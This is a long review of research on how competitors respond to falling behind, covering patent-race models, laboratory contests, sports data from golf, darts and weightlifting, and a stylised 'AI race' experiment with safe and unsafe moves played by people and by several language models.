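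Pannunzio, Shaffer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Strategies in a Sequential Contest with Failures*, analyze this choice for a competitor who moves second and knows what it has to match, like a weightlifter choosing what to attempt after a rival's successful lift. Greater effort makes failure more likely, and failure has a cost, such as an injury. The second competitor should try to match the first only if its chance of failing is below

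1/(1 + cost of failure/difference between the prizes).

If there is no penalty for failure, the second competitor should try whenever it has any chance of success. If the penalty equals the difference between the prizes, it should try only if its chance of failure is below one half, and if the penalty is three times that difference, only if the chance is below one quarter. In this model a competitor receives the second prize even if it gives up, so a larger second prize again makes it give up sooner. The first competitor also benefits from the penalty its rival faces, because it can force the rival out with less effort and less risk to itself.

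Some accidents would harm every competitor, so a laggard that quits avoids causing one itself but is still exposed to one caused by the leader. Fudenberg and Koh model a race to develop dangerous technology. In their model, firms facing a high risk of disaster relative to their profits would each prefer to stop only if their rivals stopped too. When these firms can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm continues while it waits for the others to give up.

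## Laboratory contests with paid participants

In an experiment, unlike in real research, economists can set the prize and the cost of effort and measure the gap between contestants exactly. The participants are usually students competing by computer for small sums, and their effort is usually money they give up for a better chance of winning. They tend to spend less when they fall behind, as most of the models predict, but many keep spending at gaps where the models predict they will quit.

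### A race to 16 points

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran 470 races among 94 participants in Montreal. Two players raced to 16 points for a prize of 20 units, worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could buy one point for 0.2 units, two points for 0.8 units, or none. If both players bought points, each also received a free point, which represented firms learning from each other's research. Some races started level, and in others one player started two or four points ahead.

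The theory is a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' patent race model. Tied players should each add two points a round. A player two or more points behind should quit at once, leaving the leader to finish at the cheaper pace.

In the experiment, players put in the most effort when tied, less when ahead and the least when behind. In the longer races, average effort on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.65 for tied players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for trailing players. The trailing players' effort depended heavily on the size of the gap.

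| Gap in points | Laggards who added nothing | Laggards who added one point | Laggards who added two points | Leaders who added two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% | 51% |

When the gap was five points or more, laggards added nothing in about 94 percent of cases. So most people did quit, but at a gap of about four points instead of two. At smaller gaps, many laggards tried to catch up and many leaders paid extra to stop them.

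Trying to catch up rarely worked. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time, counting shared wins, so players who started behind won outright in at most about one race in twenty. If both players made full effort in a long race that started with a gap of two, the player behind spent 4 units and needed a one-in-five chance of winning outright to break even. Pairs in these races together earned about 20 percent less than they could have, whereas in theory they would have lost nothing.

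Laggards also made less effort in the second half of a session. Half the sessions began with the long races and half with the short ones, and laggards' average effort fell in both orders, from 1.10 to 0.95 in one and from 0.97 to 0.59 in the other. Experience therefore probably explains the drop better than the length of the race.

Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after a round in which they received the free point, and concluded that such spillovers encourage research. But only players who had just invested could receive the point, so part of this pattern may simply reflect players who kept investing.

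In *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment*, Zizzo (2002) found less support for theory. He tested Harris and Vickers's race model, in which the leader should outspend the follower. Leaders did not spend more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Chance affected progress in this race but not in Kassab and Xie's, and this may have given laggards more hope. But the theory already allows for chance, so chance can't explain why Zizzo's participants departed from it.

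Other experiments fall between these two. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014), in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, describe a patent-race experiment by Silipo in which laggards tended to give up when the two players were not cooperating. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, had participants compete for a series of prizes, and in most versions one side became an entrenched leader. In theory, small changes to the rules should have determined whether a leader became entrenched, but participants reacted to them much less than the theory predicted.

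Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-three contest experiments*, tested a short race in which a lottery decided each battle. In theory, the loser of the first battle spends a third as much on the second as the winner does. Participants spent more than predicted, but their pattern of effort fitted the theory. Mago and colleagues found no sign that winning or losing also affected effort through confidence. A prize for each battle raised effort and made a third battle more likely. The losers seem to have been responding to their incentives, and changing those incentives could raise their effort.

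### Quitters and fighters

In *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, Klein and Schmutzler (2021) compared falling behind in a contest with losing an earlier, separate contest. In their experiment, 96 students in Zurich competed in pairs over two periods. In each period, they chose an effort between 0 and 55, and the computer added a random amount to it. In one version, the player with the higher total over both periods won 300 points. In another, each period was a separate contest for 150 points, so the loser of the first period did not start the second behind.

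In theory, both players make the same effort in the second period of either version. To test this, Klein and Schmutzler compared first-period winners and losers who had made the same effort in that period. With separate prizes, the losers exceeded the predicted effort of 23 by about 11 and the winners by about 5. Klein and Schmutzler attribute the difference to a desire for revenge. With a single prize, the losers worked about as hard as predicted and the winners slightly harder. This difference was only about 2 units, so on average being behind reduced effort by little more than the theory predicts.

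However, few laggards made close to the average effort. With a single prize, 24 percent of them made no effort in the second period and 23 percent made the maximum effort. Among laggards with gaps larger than the median, about 40 percent made no effort and just under 20 percent made the maximum. Among those closer to the leader, fewer than 10 percent made no effort and about 30 percent made the maximum. Leaders did not split in this way. The laggards' average might also have been higher without the limit of 55, which may have held some of them back.

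Klein and Schmutzler explain the split by differences in how much people enjoy winning. Suppose a laggard thinks that full effort, which costs about 100 points, would give a 30 percent chance of winning, and that anything much less would give almost none. If the player cares only about the prize of 300 points, full effort has an expected return of 90, so the player should quit. If the pleasure of winning is worth another 100 points, the expected return is 120, so the player should make the full effort. Moderate effort suits neither player, so a small difference in motivation can lead to opposite choices.

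### Money already spent

In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) had 180 students in Abu Dhabi bid in two stages for 20 dirhams (about 5 US dollars). The higher total bid won, and both players paid their bids. In one version, players saw each other's exact bids after the first stage. The difference then worked like a head start in an all-pay auction, so a player who was 10 dirhams behind should have quit half the time.

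The table compares the theory with the estimates of Goel and colleagues for a laggard who bid nothing in the first stage.

| Gap in dirhams | Predicted chance of quitting | Estimated chance of quitting | Predicted average second bid | Estimated average second bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 18% | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 25% | 36% | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 50% | 48% | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| 15 | 75% | 55% | 4.4 | 5.4 |

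Participants quit more often than predicted when the gap was small and less often when it was large. The average bid rose slightly until the gap reached about 4 dirhams, then fell. The evidence that more laggards quit as the gap grows is fairly strong, but the estimates for the average bid are imprecise. Goel and colleagues added their hypotheses about discouragement after registering the plan for the experiment, so this part of the study was more exploratory than the rest.

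Laggards also bid more if they had already spent more. At any given gap, each extra dirham a laggard had bid in the first stage was associated with about half a dirham more in the second and a chance of quitting about 3 percentage points lower. Leaders' second-stage bids showed almost no such relationship.

This looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue because they have already paid. However, the participants chose their own first bids, so those who like to bid high may simply have done so in both stages. To separate the two explanations, Goel and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment in which the experimenters set the first-stage costs.

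### Weaker competitors and larger prizes

In half the sessions of March and Sahm's experiment, one player in each pair received two lottery tickets for every point spent, while the other received one. Neither player was behind in any session. The 192 participants first competed for 200 points, worth 2 euros, and later for 1,000. In theory, each player in an uneven pair should spend 11 percent less than a player in an even pair, whatever the prize.

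Only the weaker players cut their effort noticeably. When the prize was small, they spent 10 percent less than players in even contests, although this difference was statistically significant only after March and Sahm controlled for participants' personal characteristics. When the prize was large, they spent 27 percent less, more than twice the predicted reduction.

In the rounds with the large prize, the weaker players' average effort rose from 155 points in the first three rounds to 230 in the last three. Much of this rise may reflect a change in who played the weaker role rather than fading discouragement. March and Sahm first gave the role to the more cautious half of the participants and then, midway through these rounds, to the less cautious half, and cautious people spent less when the prize was large.

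March and Sahm suggest that the stronger players kept up their effort because people who expect to win find losing more painful. They also cite an experiment by Rockenbach and Waligora in which stronger players did reduce their effort when the disparity was four to one.

### A favorite that chooses the risk

Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck (2008), in *Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition*, tested how risk affects effort. They paired 180 students in Cologne, and in each pair an effort cost the favorite less than the underdog. The favorite first chose low or high risk, which determined how much luck would affect the result. Both players then decided whether to make an effort, and the winner received 100 talers, worth 10 euros. An effort raised a player's chance of winning by 25 percentage points at low risk and 12.5 at high risk, so it was worth making only if it cost less than 25 or 12.5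 talers, respectively.

Kräkel and colleagues varied the costs to isolate three reasons for choosing a level of risk.

- **Discouragement effect.** An effort costs the underdog 24 and the favorite 8. At low risk both make it, and each wins half the time. At high risk the underdog gives up and the favorite wins 62.5 percent of the time, so the favorite should choose high risk.
- **Cost effect.** The costs are 24 and 22. At high risk neither player makes an effort, and both save the money while still winning half the time. The favorite should again choose high risk.
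- **Likelihood effect.** The costs are 60 and 8, so only the favorite should make an effort at either level of risk. It wins 75 percent of the time at low risk and 62.5 percent at high risk, and should choose low risk.

"Discouragement effect" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because it refers to the favorite's reason for taking a risk.

| Effect tested | Risk the favorite should choose | Favorites who chose high risk | Underdogs who made an effort at low risk | Underdogs who made an effort at high risk |
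|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discouragement | High | 30% | 53% | 24% |
| Cost | High | 55% | 62% | 45% |
| Likelihood | Low | 28% | 22% | 12% |

The data clearly supported the likelihood effect. They gave some support to the cost effect. Favorites chose high risk much more often when it could save both players money, although not significantly more than half the time. Favorites did not take risks to discourage their rivals.

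High risk did discourage underdogs, however. In the discouragement version, they were less than half as likely to make an effort at high risk as at low risk. But nearly half gave up even at low risk, where an effort would have earned them only one taler (10 cents) more than it cost. About half the favorites expected their rival to give up even at low risk. Given how often underdogs made an effort, a favorite who made one would have won about 62 percent of the time at low risk and 59 percent at high risk. Choosing low risk was therefore sensible, even though it contradicted the theory.

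This experiment didn't let underdogs choose the level of risk, so it didn't test whether laggards gamble. In theory, they would have chosen high risk in all three versions. Kräkel and colleagues mention an experiment by Nieken with equally strong players, in which only about half of the players chose high risk, although all would have benefited from it. Dechenaux and colleagues suggest that people dislike random shocks to their results. If laggards share this dislike, they may gamble less than the models predict, even though they need luck more than equal competitors do.

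### Why people keep going

Enjoyment of winning, a common explanation for overspending, has the same effect as a larger prize, so it should keep a laggard in the contest longer. In the earlier example with a prize of 100 and a cost of 5, the laggard quits at a gap of 2.29. If winning brings satisfaction worth another 50, the laggard needs only a 3.3 percent chance of winning to continue and quits at a gap of about 2.67.

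Enjoyment of winning is hard to measure separately from mistakes. Someone who bids for a prize of no value may like winning or may have misunderstood the game. Dechenaux and colleagues point out that a person who makes mistakes when bidding for such a prize would probably also make them when bidding for real money. Klein and Schmutzler found no significant relationship between participants' answers to a questionnaire on competitiveness and their effort.

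The pattern of overspending also suggests that enjoyment is only part of the explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the overspending common in lottery contests does not always appear in ranking contests or two-player all-pay auctions, although love of winning alone should raise spending in all of them. In Goel and colleagues' two-player auctions, total bids exceeded the prize's value by an average of only 7 to 9 percent.

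Mistakes should become rarer with practice, as they did among Kassab and Xie's laggards, but Chowdhury and colleagues cite experiments with a tug-of-war and a game of siege in which overspending did not decline over time.

When stakes are small, participants lose little money by making mistakes. In Kassab and Xie's race, a hopeless attempt to catch up cost at most 20 Canadian cents a round. Klein and Schmutzler paid participants for only one of the 30 rounds, chosen at random. Larger stakes may increase discouragement. In March and Sahm's experiment, the weaker players cut their effort by much more when the prize was five times as large. But all the participants played for the small prize first, so they were also more experienced when they played for the large one.

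### From students to firms and states

Firms that fall behind have more reason to quit than students do. Their losses are much larger, and they can move staff and money to other projects, while a student who quits usually just waits for the round to end. This suggests that firms would give up at smaller gaps than students do.

Other differences may instead make governments slower to quit than laboratory participants. Participants can repeat a contest ten or twenty times and learn when to quit, but a government may enter a comparable race only once in a generation, so it may behave more like participants in their first few rounds. The officials who decide whether to continue are also spending other people's money, and they may have to defend what they have already spent. National prestige could have the same effect on a government as the enjoyment of winning has on a participant, and a government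 has much more money to spend.

The theory therefore predicts the direction of a laggard's response more reliably than the gap at which it will quit. Kassab and Xie's participants gave up as the gap grew, but at roughly twice the predicted distance. Predictions of average effort are also a poor guide to a single rival's effort. If firms and states behave like Klein and Schmutzler's laggards, a leader whose model predicts moderate effort from a rival should prepare for either no effort or all-out effort.

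## Golfers facing Tiger Woods and weightlifters chasing the leaders

Professional athletes have years of practice and compete for much larger prizes than the students in laboratory contests. Officials record every result and publish the rankings, so economists can usually tell who was ahead, by how much, and what each competitor knew at the time. Effort is harder to observe. A golfer's score depends on nerves, the weather and the course as well as preparation, so a bad score doesn't prove that the golfer stopped trying.

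### Tiger Woods and the rest of the field

Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011), one of the most influential studies of discouragement in sport, is about golfers who competed against Tiger Woods when he was far better than anyone else. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009) describes an earlier version of the study, based on results from 1999 to 2006 on the PGA Tour, the main men's circuit in the United States.

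Woods skipped some tournaments, so Brown could compare each player's scores on the same course with and without Woods in the field. A simpler comparison would be misleading, partly because the tournaments Woods chose may have been on harder courses. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017) repeated the study in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*. In their data, top-ranked golfers scored about six strokes worse in tournaments with Woods, but the difference fell to about one stroke when the researchers adjusted for the course, the weather, the prize money and the other entrants.

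Brown found that when Woods played, the others scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 strokes worse over all four. The effect came from "exempt" players, whose recent results let them enter any tournament without qualifying. They scored nearly one stroke worse over a tournament. Weaker players' scores didn't change, which suggests that organizers weren't making courses harder for Woods. If the exempt players had scored one stroke better against him, Woods would have won about $43 million over the period instead of $48 million.

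The effect grew when Woods was playing well and disappeared when he was in a slump. This is Brown's best evidence for discouragement, because a slump improves everyone else's chances while Woods remains just as famous. Brown also found no sign that Woods's rivals took riskier shots, which should have produced more eagles (two strokes under par on a hole) as well as more bad holes. Sports Illustrated's *Superstar Effect* (2010) reports that in data extended to early 2010, the rivals made fewer eagles and more bogeys (one stroke over par) when Woods played better.

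The prizes help explain why only the better players reacted. According to Babington and colleagues, the winner of a PGA tournament receives 18 percent of the prize money, the runner-up 10.8 percent and the player in 70th place 0.2 percent. If Woods is certain to win, the most anyone else can earn falls by two fifths, but a golfer who expects to finish 70th loses almost nothing.

Brown's golfers faced a strong rival, but they were not yet behind. The effect appeared in the first round, which everybody starts level.

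### Repeating the golf study

According to Babington and colleagues, Connolly and Rendleman (2014) found that Brown's effect was not robust when they added tournaments that Brown had left out, or when they allowed for conditions that all the players in a tournament share. If the greens are unusually difficult one week, everybody scores worse, so a hundred bad scores from that week are much weaker evidence than they appear. Brown had noted that handling this problem in a different way gave similar results.

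The table shows how much worse top-20 golfers scored when Woods played. The estimates in the last column adjust for both shared conditions and players' good or bad seasons.

| Period | Brown's estimate (strokes) | Babington and colleagues' closest replication | Their estimate with more tournaments | Standard error of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
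| All four rounds | 1.36 | 1.17 | 1.09 | 1.03 |

The new estimates are close to Brown's, but the one for the whole tournament is compatible with anything from an improvement of about one stroke to a decline of about three. Babington and colleagues fairly conclude that there is little robust evidence of a superstar effect, but their results would also be unsurprising if the true effect were twice Brown's estimate. The evidence for a first-round effect is stronger, although the effect is only marginally significant in the larger sample.

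Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) found that golfers who happened to be paired with Woods did no worse than others. Babington and colleagues also cite this result, asking how Woods could discourage the whole field if he didn't intimidate the people playing beside him. But his presence reduces every entrant's chance of winning, whoever their partner is. The pairing result is therefore evidence against intimidation, but it does little to weaken Brown's explanation.

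Evidence of similar effects elsewhere was weaker. When Annika Sörenstam, the dominant player in women's golf, played in a tournament, her top-ranked rivals scored 0.1 strokes worse in the first round and 0.6 strokes better overall, but neither difference was statistically significant. The skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn had no clear effect on the times of their top-ranked rivals.

Maier's presence did seem to affect weaker skiers in the men's downhill. When he raced, the middle group was about 5 percentage points more likely to finish, and the lowest group about 8 points. Skiers can gain time by taking a more dangerous line, but if the weaker skiers had taken more risks, they should have finished less often. Babington and colleagues suggest that competing with a star improved these skiers' performance. However, the skiers' times were also about two seconds slower, though that estimate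 is imprecise, so they may have been skiing more cautiously.

### Swimmers and sprinters

Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies in which sprinters and swimmers did better against stars. These athletes could see each other during a race, so a fast rival may have helped them by setting the pace, even while reducing their chance of winning. Babington and colleagues excluded such sports for this reason.

The evidence from swimming on whether stars improve their rivals' performance is also mixed. Yamane and Hayashi (2015), in *Peer Effects among Swimmers*, found that swimmers went faster with a neighbor behind them than with the next lane empty, but slower with a neighbor ahead. This resembles races in which the leader works harder than the follower. By contrast, Jane (2015), in *Peer Effects and Individual Performance*, found that student swimmers in Taiwan performed better against faster competitors.

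Bottan and Bernhardt (2024), in *Small Fish in a Big Pool*, studied American club swimmers who had just moved into an older age group, where they compared less well with their competitors. On average they swam significantly slower after the move. The slowdown was largest among swimmers of middle and high ability, while the bottom third showed no significant change. Brown's weaker golfers didn't react either, possibly because both groups had little chance of winning even before the competition became stronger.

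### The weaker and the stronger side in darts

A golf tournament has too many entrants to show how a favorite and an underdog respond to each other, but a darts match has only two players, and neither can interfere with the other's throws. In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) analyzed 4,776 professional darts matches from 2010 to 2020. They measured performance by the average score for three darts early in each game, when players try only to score as many points as possible. Favorites averaged about 102 and underdogs about 98.

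When a favorite's past scores are 10 percent better than the underdog's instead of 5 percent, the underdog scores about 0.75 points lower for every three darts and the favorite about 0.3 points higher. In the first half of a match, the two effects are roughly 0.6 points each. The favorite's improvement disappears in the second half, but the underdog continues to do worse.

Poor form could produce the same pattern, because a player whose form has slipped is likely to be a bigger underdog and to score less. Brox and Goller got similar results when they controlled for ability in several other ways, so form is probably not the main explanation. It is less clear what the underdogs were saving, since throwing darts takes little energy. Perhaps they concentrated less.

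The favorites didn't ease off, contrary to the familiar account, and neither did March and Sahm's stronger players in the laboratory. Brox and Goller suggest that favorites may perform badly under the pressure of a close match or be especially anxious to avoid losing to a much weaker opponent.

The player who throws first in a match has a small head start. When underdogs threw first, they scored about 0.7 points higher, while favorites' scores didn't change significantly. The favorite's chance of winning fell by about 7 percentage points. Underdogs improved most in the most unequal matches. In a lottery contest, a player with a head start makes less effort, but here the head start seems to have encouraged the weaker side to try harder.

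Favorites also played slightly worse when they expected a strong opponent in the next round, which is discouragement in Konrad's broad sense.

### Weightlifters who announce their risks

When an athlete fails, an observer usually can't tell whether they took a large risk or performed badly. In weightlifting the two are easier to separate, because athletes must announce each weight before they try to lift it. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

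Each athlete has six attempts, three at each of two types of lift, and the final score is the sum of the best successful lift of each type. After a failure, the athlete can try the same weight again or a heavier one. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds, but each extra kilogram reduces the chance of success by a little over one percentage point.

Athletes succeed in about 80 percent of their first attempts at the second type of lift, the clean and jerk, but in only about a third of their last. Rankings therefore change a lot during a competition, and an athlete's highest and lowest ranks differ by more than six places on average. This let Genakos and Pagliero compare the same athlete at different ranks in the same competition, and so separate the effect of rank from that of ability.

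The table gives the differences from first place implied by their estimates.

| Rank before the attempt | Extra weight announced (kg) | Extra chance of lifting a given weight (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 21 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 25 |

Weightlifters take more risk as they fall from first to about sixth place, then less as they fall further. In sixth place they attempt an extra 1.8 kg, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. This lowers their chance of success by only about two percentage points, so the added risk is small. A simpler method also found a peak at sixth place, but the extra weight was only 0.7 to 0.9 kg, and the extra risk lasted until about 17th place.

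With this simpler method, risk increased most from first to second place and from third to fourth. One would expect this from the prizes, since the leader has nothing to gain from a change in the ranking and an athlete in fourth place is just short of a medal.

The weight athletes announced also varied with the distance to their nearest rivals. Athletes who were close to the rival above them and far from the one below announced 1.2 kg more than athletes who were close to both. Those who were far from the rival above and close to the one below announced 1.2 kg less.

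The last column of the table shows that leaders perform worse than athletes lower down, even when the weight is the same. Genakos and Pagliero attribute this to psychological pressure. Leaders might also be more tired, but controlling for the total weight they had already attempted made little difference. Athletes were also less likely to succeed when many rivals had similar scores. Their success rate was lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships, by about 9 percentage points for athletes who competed in both kinds of competition in the same year. Genakos and Pagliero found similar results in competitive diving.

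### Why the lowest-ranked athletes play safe

The rise and fall in risk-taking resembles the hypothetical example of a laggard who works safely, then gambles, then quits. Athletes far behind the leaders may stop gambling because they are discouraged. If so, we would expect some of them to stop trying as well.

Weightlifters can skip an attempt without a penalty, but they did so in only about 1 percent of cases. Low-ranked athletes were also more likely to lift the weight they had announced, which would be surprising if they had lost interest. The absence of pressure could be hiding some loss of effort, but the success rates show no direct sign of it.

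Models in which quitting saves nothing don't explain the pattern either. An athlete who has already trained for months and traveled to the competition saves little by quitting, but in those models such an athlete keeps taking risks no matter how far behind.

Low-ranked athletes may have become cautious because they were competing for places in the ranking rather than a medal. A successful lift would have moved an athlete in 10th place up by 1.6 places on average, one in 20th by 3.7 and one in 35th by 8.9. Athletes near the bottom could therefore gain several places with an ordinary lift and had less reason to risk a failure. Some may also have been defending their place, since athletes with a rival close behind and nobody close ahead chose lighter weights. But risk still rose and fell with rank after Genakos and Pagliero controlled for how close an athlete's rivals were. Their measure of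 closeness was rough, however, and counted 90 percent of athletes as close to the rivals both ahead and behind.

Later evidence from bench-press competitions makes defense a less convincing explanation. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, studied amateurs who also declare each weight in advance. These lifters chose heavier weights both when a rival below put them under pressure and when they were chasing a rival above. They were slightly more likely to succeed when defending their rank and less likely when trying to improve it, especially on the third and last attempt. Professionals with medals and sponsorship at stake may react differently.

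The bench-press competitions had no prize money, and Nishihata and Otani suggest that the lifters wanted to beat their personal bests as well as their rivals. The same motive could explain the caution of low-ranked weightlifters. An athlete trying for a personal best has no reason to choose a different weight after dropping from 20th to 25th, and Genakos and Pagliero found that rank had little influence near the bottom. Genakos and Pagliero didn't include personal bests in their estimates, so they couldn't test this explanation. On the available evidence, athletes far behind the leaders probably gave up on a medal but kept trying for another goal.

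### Soccer teams that lose the first game

A leader may extend its lead because it works harder or because the laggard's gambles fail. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, tried to separate these explanations using professional soccer contests decided over two games. Each team has an advantage in one game, and chance determines which team has it first. That team is more likely to take the lead, whatever its ability. If leading makes a team work harder, as in the multistage races, having the advantage first should help it win the contest.

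Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach found no evidence that leading increased effort, and only a negligible increase in risk-taking by trailing teams. This evidence is useful because the order was random, whereas golfers and skiers choose which competitions to enter. It is less informative about large gaps, since two professional teams are often still close after one game, and the trailing team has to play the second game anyway.

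## An experimental AI race with safe and unsafe moves

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed a contest that let a player who was behind go faster by taking less care, which none of the laboratory contests described so far allowed. They recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy." In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move took a player 1 step forward and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps.

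The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Each round also paid a small amount immediately. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. An Unsafe move therefore paid 1.4 units more than a Safe one, whatever the other player did.

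At the end of the race, only a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe a third of the time faced a 20 percent chance.

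The table shows a player's expected earnings in a race of average length.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

In the two riskier versions, a pair did far better if both players were careful. But a single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe, and it added little risk. Even in the 90 percent version, a player who made one Unsafe move in nine rounds could expect about 99 units.

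### What predicted Unsafe moves

The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onward. On average, participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. In both versions, 56 percent of moves were Unsafe.

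The rate was 64 percent in the 10 percent version, but they ran it later and with a different mix of participants. About 69 percent were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference between versions was not significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

The other findings come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after these results. In their main regressions, the strongest predictor of an Unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. Suppose a player would choose Unsafe half the time after a round in which both players chose Safe. The estimates imply that this share would rise to about 65 percent if the opponent had chosen Unsafe instead.

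Players were paired at random, so reckless people choosing reckless partners can't explain this. But an opponent's last move is partly a response to the player's own earlier moves, so the figure doesn't measure copying alone. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others, and in that regression the effect was less than half as large and just short of significance. The strongest predictor there was the player's own last move, and people who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again.

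### Whether falling behind made people reckless

The effect of a player's position in the race depended on what happened in the previous round. The next table uses the fullest of the main regressions and assumes, for illustration, that a player who is tied chooses Unsafe half the time.

| Previous round | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead | Coefficient per step ahead |
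|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 57% | 43% | −0.296 |
| Player chose Safe, opponent Unsafe | 52% | 48% | −0.078 |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent Safe | 46% | 54% | +0.170 |
| Both chose Unsafe | 45% | 55% | +0.205 |

The claim in the study's title rests mainly on the first row. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe than one who was ahead. This result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant when the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113).

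The estimate changes sign after a player's own Unsafe move, because the regression adds 0.466 to the coefficient. This change (p = 0.011) is better established than the first result, but it doesn't prove that the new coefficient is above zero. Rounds that followed a player's own Unsafe move were also more common than those that followed a Safe one, because people chose Unsafe more than half the time. In regressions that estimate a single effect of position for all rounds, people who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was not significant at the 5 percent level.

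Unsafe moves are faster, so people who like them tend to get ahead, and the result therefore doesn't show that a lead makes people reckless. Adjusting for the first-round choice removes part of this preference's influence and reduces the estimate from 0.106 to 0.065, but some of that influence probably remains. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates are associations and not causal effects, so "drives" is too strong a word. The evidence supports the narrower claim that when both players had just made safe moves, the one who was behind was somewhat more likely to switch to an unsafe move.

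Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. The four strategies are always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With enough random behavior added, the model roughly matches how often people chose Unsafe in each version. None of the strategies depends on who is ahead, so falling behind isn't needed to explain that pattern.

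### Why giving up would have looked like recklessness

Participants had no option to quit. They could leave only by letting the two-minute limit for a decision run out, which cost them their pay. This happened during the race in only five pairs.

A player who had given up on the prize also had good reason to choose Unsafe, because it paid 1.4 units more in each round and a loser could not suffer a setback. In the formula behind the payoffs, Safe development costs a company 1 unit per round and Unsafe costs nothing. A laggard trying to save money would therefore make the same move as one trying hard to catch up, and the two can't be told apart in the data.

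In the 90 percent version, losing could even be better than winning. Suppose one player chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds, while the other chooses Safe in the first and Unsafe in the rest. The second player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units for certain. The winner expects only 11.8, because a setback is so likely. A trailing player who chose Unsafe in this version may not have wanted to catch up.

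An Unsafe move was also not a gamble on faster progress, since it always gained half a step more than a Safe one. It narrowed the gap only if the leader chose Safe. The gaps were small, at most 2.5 steps after five rounds, so the experiment could provide little evidence about competitors who are far behind.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The team included both researchers from the human study. Each of seven models played against a copy of itself, and the team compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

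To see what each model responded to, Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict that model's next move from five facts, including the opponent's last move and the gap. The last two columns show how much the program relied on each of those two, as a share of its reliance on all five.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Reliance on the opponent's last move | Reliance on the gap |
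|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 27% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its opponent's last move was much less useful for predicting its next move. Claude Sonnet 5 relied on the opponent's last move about as much as people did but chose Unsafe far less often. The figure for Claude Opus 5's reliance on that move is misleading because the model chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent's last move therefore mostly indicated which version of the game they were playing.

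These percentages don't show whether being behind made a player more or less careful. Pham and colleagues report that for several models the estimated effect of position was weak, had the opposite sign from the effect in humans, or was too unreliable to use. The five facts also predicted what people did only slightly better than chance.

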